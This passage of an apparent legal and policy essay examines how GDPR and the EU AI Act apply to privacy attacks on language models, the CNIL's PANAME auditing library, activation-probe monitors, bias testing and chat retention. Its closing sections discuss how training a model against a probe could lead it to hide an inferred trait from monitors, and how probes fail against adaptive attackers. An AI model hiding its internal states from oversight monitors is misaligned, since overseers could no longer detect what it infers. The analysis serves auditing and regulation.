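Attack tests are more informative. Besides membership inference, the EDPB mentions attribute inference, in which the tester knows part of someone's record, such as a name and home town, and uses the model to work out the rest. In model inversion and reconstruction attacks, the tester tries to reconstruct training data from the model, such as a face from a face recognition system. The EDPB warns that passing such tests is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested. A developer would therefore have to retest an unchanged model whenever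 researchers found a better attack.

### What outputs can and cannot show

Outside testers often see only what a customer sees, as the Canadian regulators did with ChatGPT. Suppose a model gives the woman's diagnosis in 1% of its answers to a particular question. A tester who asks the question n times will see the diagnosis at least once with probability

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If a model states a diagnosis in 1% of its answers to a question, a tester has about a 10% chance of seeing it at least once in 10 attempts and a 63% chance in 100. Reaching a 95% chance takes 299 attempts. If the diagnosis does not appear in 100 answers, the tester can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3%. These figures apply to one wording of the question. Another wording might produce the diagnosis every time, and an output filter could hide it whatever the wording.

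A tester with access to the token probabilities can calculate the chance of an exact answer in one run. With the weights, they can also bypass the filter, examine the activations, and train the model a little further to see whether more details emerge. If they have the training data too, they can compare the model's behaviour on records inside and outside that data.

A tester can use a model's outputs to prove that it contains someone's data, but not to rule this out. Access to the weights makes a negative result more convincing but not conclusive, because the weights have no index of people to search.

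### The French auditing tool

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, helped build a tool for these tests. It launched the project in June 2025 with the research institute Inria, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI and PEReN, a government unit for digital regulation. The CNIL's *PANAME* explains that existing tests needed a lot of development before companies could use them, and that there was no common framework. The partners released the first version of the tool on 7 December 2026, according to Lausson's *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA* (2026).

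PANAME is a free software library that connects to a model, prepares a dataset, runs attacks, calculates the risk and writes a report. The attacks include membership inference, attribute inference and reconstruction, and can be run with or without access to the model's internals. Data Governance Signal's *CNIL, Inria, PEReN and ANSSI release PANAME, an open-source library* reports that about thirty companies tried it before its release. The partners stress that a clean result cannot rule out leaks. They plan a scientific challenge and a workshop in early 2027.

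Some attacks would be difficult to run on a frontier model because they require shadow models, imitations that the tester trains for comparison. In CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt (AMI)* (2026), the call for volunteers, the partners asked whether companies could supply such models and named computing power as a possible obstacle. The tool looks for information about training data, so it could help find the woman's memorised diagnosis, but it was not designed to reveal whether a model infers that the swimmer has diabetes.

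PANAME supports the wider procedure in CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), which providers can use to determine whether the regulation applies to their model. The CNIL also runs Genmod, a tool that traces which open-weight models derive from which others, and updated it in August 2026. If a tester found the diagnosis in one model, they could use Genmod to identify other models to test.

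### The test as processing

The CNIL accepts that its own tests can count as processing if the model may have been trained on personal data. For the trial of PANAME, it considered that companies could treat the tests as scientific research, and so as compatible with the data's original purpose. Each company was responsible for its own tests and had to identify a legal ground for them. It also had to meet several safeguards:

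- It could not base any decision about an individual on the results.
- It had to use a secure environment and limit access to authorised staff.
- It had to restrict the tests to the research purpose and keep a record of them.

The CNIL classed the testing as research partly because of the common method, the public partners and the plan to share what they learned. A company that privately runs the same test before a product launch has a weaker claim to be doing research. Legitimate interest is the more obvious legal ground, since the company must be able to demonstrate that it complies with the GDPR. But if the test extracts a diagnosis, the company is handling health data and also needs an exception under Article 9. A careful tester would record that the attack succeeded and delete the extracted text.

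### Monitors for malicious intent, self-harm and age

Some inspection continues after a model's release. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, describes probes trained to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. It reports that the results informed the probes Google has deployed in public versions of Gemini. Probes use activations the model already computes, so running one costs over 10,000 times less than having a language model check every request.

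The most accurate system combined a probe with a language model. It lets a request through if the probe's score is very low, flags it if the score is very high, and sends the rest, which can be fewer than 10% of requests, to the language model. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the monitor. Legitimate security work looks very similar to an attack, so false alarms are hard to avoid.

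A provider that runs such a monitor can no longer argue that nobody reads its models' activations. The score relates to a user whom the provider can usually identify, and is meant to evaluate what that user is doing. Producing it is probably profiling, which is lawful if the provider has a legal ground. Which ground applies depends on what the monitor looks for.

A provider can rely on legitimate interest to detect malicious intent. The EDPB gives detecting fraudulent behaviour and threats to an information system as possible examples of such an interest. A probe that produces a single score and discards the activations is also less intrusive than methods such as having staff read chats. However, Article 10 of the GDPR restricts the processing of data about criminal offences, and it is unclear whether this covers an automated suspicion.

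Monitoring for self-harm is harder to justify, because a sign that someone is suicidal is health data. The GDPR allows the use of health data to protect someone's life, but only if the person is physically or legally unable to consent. That might cover an emergency, but not routinely scanning every user's messages. For that, the provider would need explicit consent or a national or EU law that permits the monitoring in the public interest. If it relies on consent, the monitor won't protect users who refuse. The message "I want to die" is health data before any monitor reads it, so a provider would have to justify processing it even with the monitor off.

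Age is not a special category of personal data, so a provider could rely on legitimate interest to estimate it, or on a legal duty where the law requires the provider to protect children. A monitor that looks for children must also estimate the age of adults. If it mistakes an adult for a child, the adult may have to show an identity document, which gives the provider more personal data than the original guess. The provider can reduce the intrusion by storing only whether the user appears to be under 18 and deleting the document after checking it.

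False alarms matter for all three monitors. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 is malicious and that a monitor catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the others. In 10 million conversations:

1,000 malicious × 90% = 900 correct flags

9,999,000 harmless × 0.1% ≈ 10,000 false flags

More than nine in ten flagged users would be innocent, although the monitor correctly clears 99.9% of harmless conversations. A provider that automatically closed accounts on this evidence would struggle to justify doing so under the GDPR's accuracy principle, and the closures might fall under Article 22's restrictions on automated decisions. A second check by a language model, followed by human review, would reduce errors but would also expose some private conversations to a human reader.

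The software around a probe determines how much information is recorded or sent elsewhere. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents an open-source library that runs probes on live traffic. The library logs the size and type of the activations instead of their values, and by default it removes the user's text before sending results to an outside service. Companies can add filters to control what else leaves the system. Google's researchers similarly redacted personal details from the real user traffic in some of their training examples.

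Purpose limitation will be harder to enforce if monitors become more flexible. Today a company has to collect examples and train a new probe for each thing it wants to detect, so it can't simply reuse a cyberattack probe to detect illnesses. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes plans for probes that users could direct with a written instruction. An employee could then change the target from "cyberattack" to "diabetes" by editing the instruction. Access controls and a log of every instruction would matter more than the probe's original design.

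### Testing for bias

Testing for bias usually requires data on the sensitive attribute that the test is meant to protect. For example, a tool might approve permits for 560 of 800 applicants from one ethnic group (70%) but only 90 of the 200 other applicants (45%). The overall approval rate of 65% would not reveal this gap. Finding it requires knowing or estimating each applicant's ethnicity.

The AI Act used to allow only providers of high-risk systems, such as certain tools for recruitment or credit scoring, to use special-category data to detect and correct bias. The amendment of July 2026 extended the permission to providers and deployers of other systems and models, including developers of general-purpose chatbots. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) states that detecting and correcting bias is a substantial public interest, which brings the processing within one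 of the exceptions in Article 9 of the GDPR. The company still needs an ordinary legal ground, normally legitimate interest.

The new Article 4a, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, allows such processing only exceptionally and where it is strictly necessary. For systems that are not high-risk, the suspected bias must be likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination. The company must also meet six conditions:

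- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- It limits reuse of the data and applies up-to-date security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
- It controls and documents access, and only authorised people bound by confidentiality can see the data.
- No other party receives the data or has access to them.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
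- Its records explain why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not do.

According to National Law Review, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor asked in January 2026 for the permission to remain confined to strictly necessary cases, clearly limited and subject to strong safeguards. The final text largely follows that advice. The text does not require anyone to test the systems it newly covers.

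The first condition will often be decisive for language models. Developers can write matched conversations that differ only in cues about ethnicity, as Yan and colleagues did with film recommendations. If these conversations reveal the bias, the developer is not allowed to use real people's data. But Holmov and colleagues found that probes trained on messages with planted clues worked poorly on natural conversations. A developer could cite this as evidence that synthetic data are not enough.

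Two of the other conditions could weaken the tests. The ban on access by other parties seems to exclude an independent auditor, unless the auditor works under the company's control or uses different data. The duty to delete the data may also prevent the company from repeating the same test on its next model, even though retraining can bring a bias back. The company could keep the overall scores and the method, but not the data about individual people.

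Article 4a requires the company to delete the sensitive data but does not mention probes trained on them. A probe for ethnicity could therefore remain after the bias test and work on any user. The GDPR would still apply to each such use, and the permission for bias testing would not cover other purposes, such as advertising.

### Keeping conversations or deleting them

Monitoring and testing both give providers reasons to keep conversations. A provider may want to investigate an attack that took place over several weeks, or check whether a new monitor would have caught it. But the GDPR lets a company keep personal data only as long as it needs the data for a stated purpose, and users can ask the company to erase their data.

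For safety logs, the usual legal ground is again legitimate interest, so users have a right to object. The EDPB notes that the provider must then stop processing the data unless it shows compelling grounds that override the user's interests, or needs the data for legal claims. A provider could probably show such grounds for an account involved in a suspected attack. Doing so would be difficult for the swimmer's question about insulin pumps, which is harmless and also counts as health data. Legitimate interest is not an exception to the ban on processing health data, so a policy of keeping every chat for general safety research is hard to defend legally.

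Keeping chats for a lawsuit has a firmer legal basis. The right to erasure does not apply to data that a company needs to establish, exercise or defend legal claims, and Article 9 has a matching exception for sensitive data. The conflict with erasure is greatest when a court demands an entire archive. In May 2025, a US magistrate judge in The New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. The duty to keep new conversations ended that September.

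A US order of this kind does not count as a legal obligation under the GDPR, which counts only obligations under EU or member state law. A company could still invoke the exception for legal claims, but it would have to show that the data are necessary for those claims. It could store the chats separately, bar their use for training or product development, and remove names before handing anything over. It should resume deletion as soon as the need ends.

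The AI Act, by contrast, will require providers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months once its rules for those systems apply, unless data protection law provides otherwise. These logs record events in the system and need not always contain the full text of a conversation. A company could therefore record that a monitor flagged a request, along with the time and the model version, without keeping all the surrounding messages.

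How long a provider stores chats matters more for language models than for many other services, because anyone with the model and an old chat can recompute the activations. If a provider keeps the swimmer's question for five years, it can apply probes that do not exist today. But deleting the conversation may destroy her only evidence if she later suspects that the chatbot treated her differently because of her diabetes.

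### Could a ban hide the inference?

Suppose a law forbade models to contain any pattern that a probe could read as "has diabetes". A developer might train the model until the probe failed, by minimising

L = E + λR

where E measures the errors in the model's answers, R measures how well the probe reads the trait, and λ sets how much the second goal counts. The model can lower R by no longer inferring the trait, or by encoding it in a form that this probe misses. If knowing about diabetes improves its answers, losing the information raises E, while hiding it does not. Training would then favour the hidden version. The rule would have left the inference in place and taken away the means of finding it.

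The available evidence makes it plausible, but does not establish, that a privacy rule would push a frontier model into hiding what it infers. Information can survive erasure in patterns that a simple probe cannot read, and a trait can affect a model's answers without appearing in its written reasoning. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* leaves open the related question of whether monitors stay reliable against models that try to evade them when developers also use probe scores in training.

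The argument applies only when a developer trains a model against a detector. Removing patient forums from the training data creates no pressure to evade a detector, and neither does erasing a pattern while a finished model runs, because its weights no longer change. A developer that does train against a probe can keep other probes out of training and use them to check whether the trait is really gone, although all the probes may miss the same pattern.

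If the trait did become hidden, auditors would find it harder to suppress the pattern for diabetes and check whether the chatbot gives worse advice because of it. The swimmer might still receive the same biased answers.

Defenders of data minimisation can reply that others can read whatever an auditor can. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that simple probes, trained on synthetic data, could recognise conversations in which a mistake might do serious harm. But it warns that applying the method to users' vulnerabilities could make manipulation or surveillance easier. A probe that helps an auditor protect people with diabetes could also help an advertiser find them. Not building the probe would prevent its misuse without relying on the company to keep its promises about how it is used.

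This is a good reason to limit probes, their scores and the chats they run on, but a weaker reason to ban the pattern the probes detect. A company could allow a diabetes probe only for a documented bias test, on a sample of conversations with no link to user accounts, and delete the probe afterwards. Such limits would still let an auditor check how the model treats the swimmer while protecting her from routine profiling, though not from someone who obtained the weights and trained a new probe.
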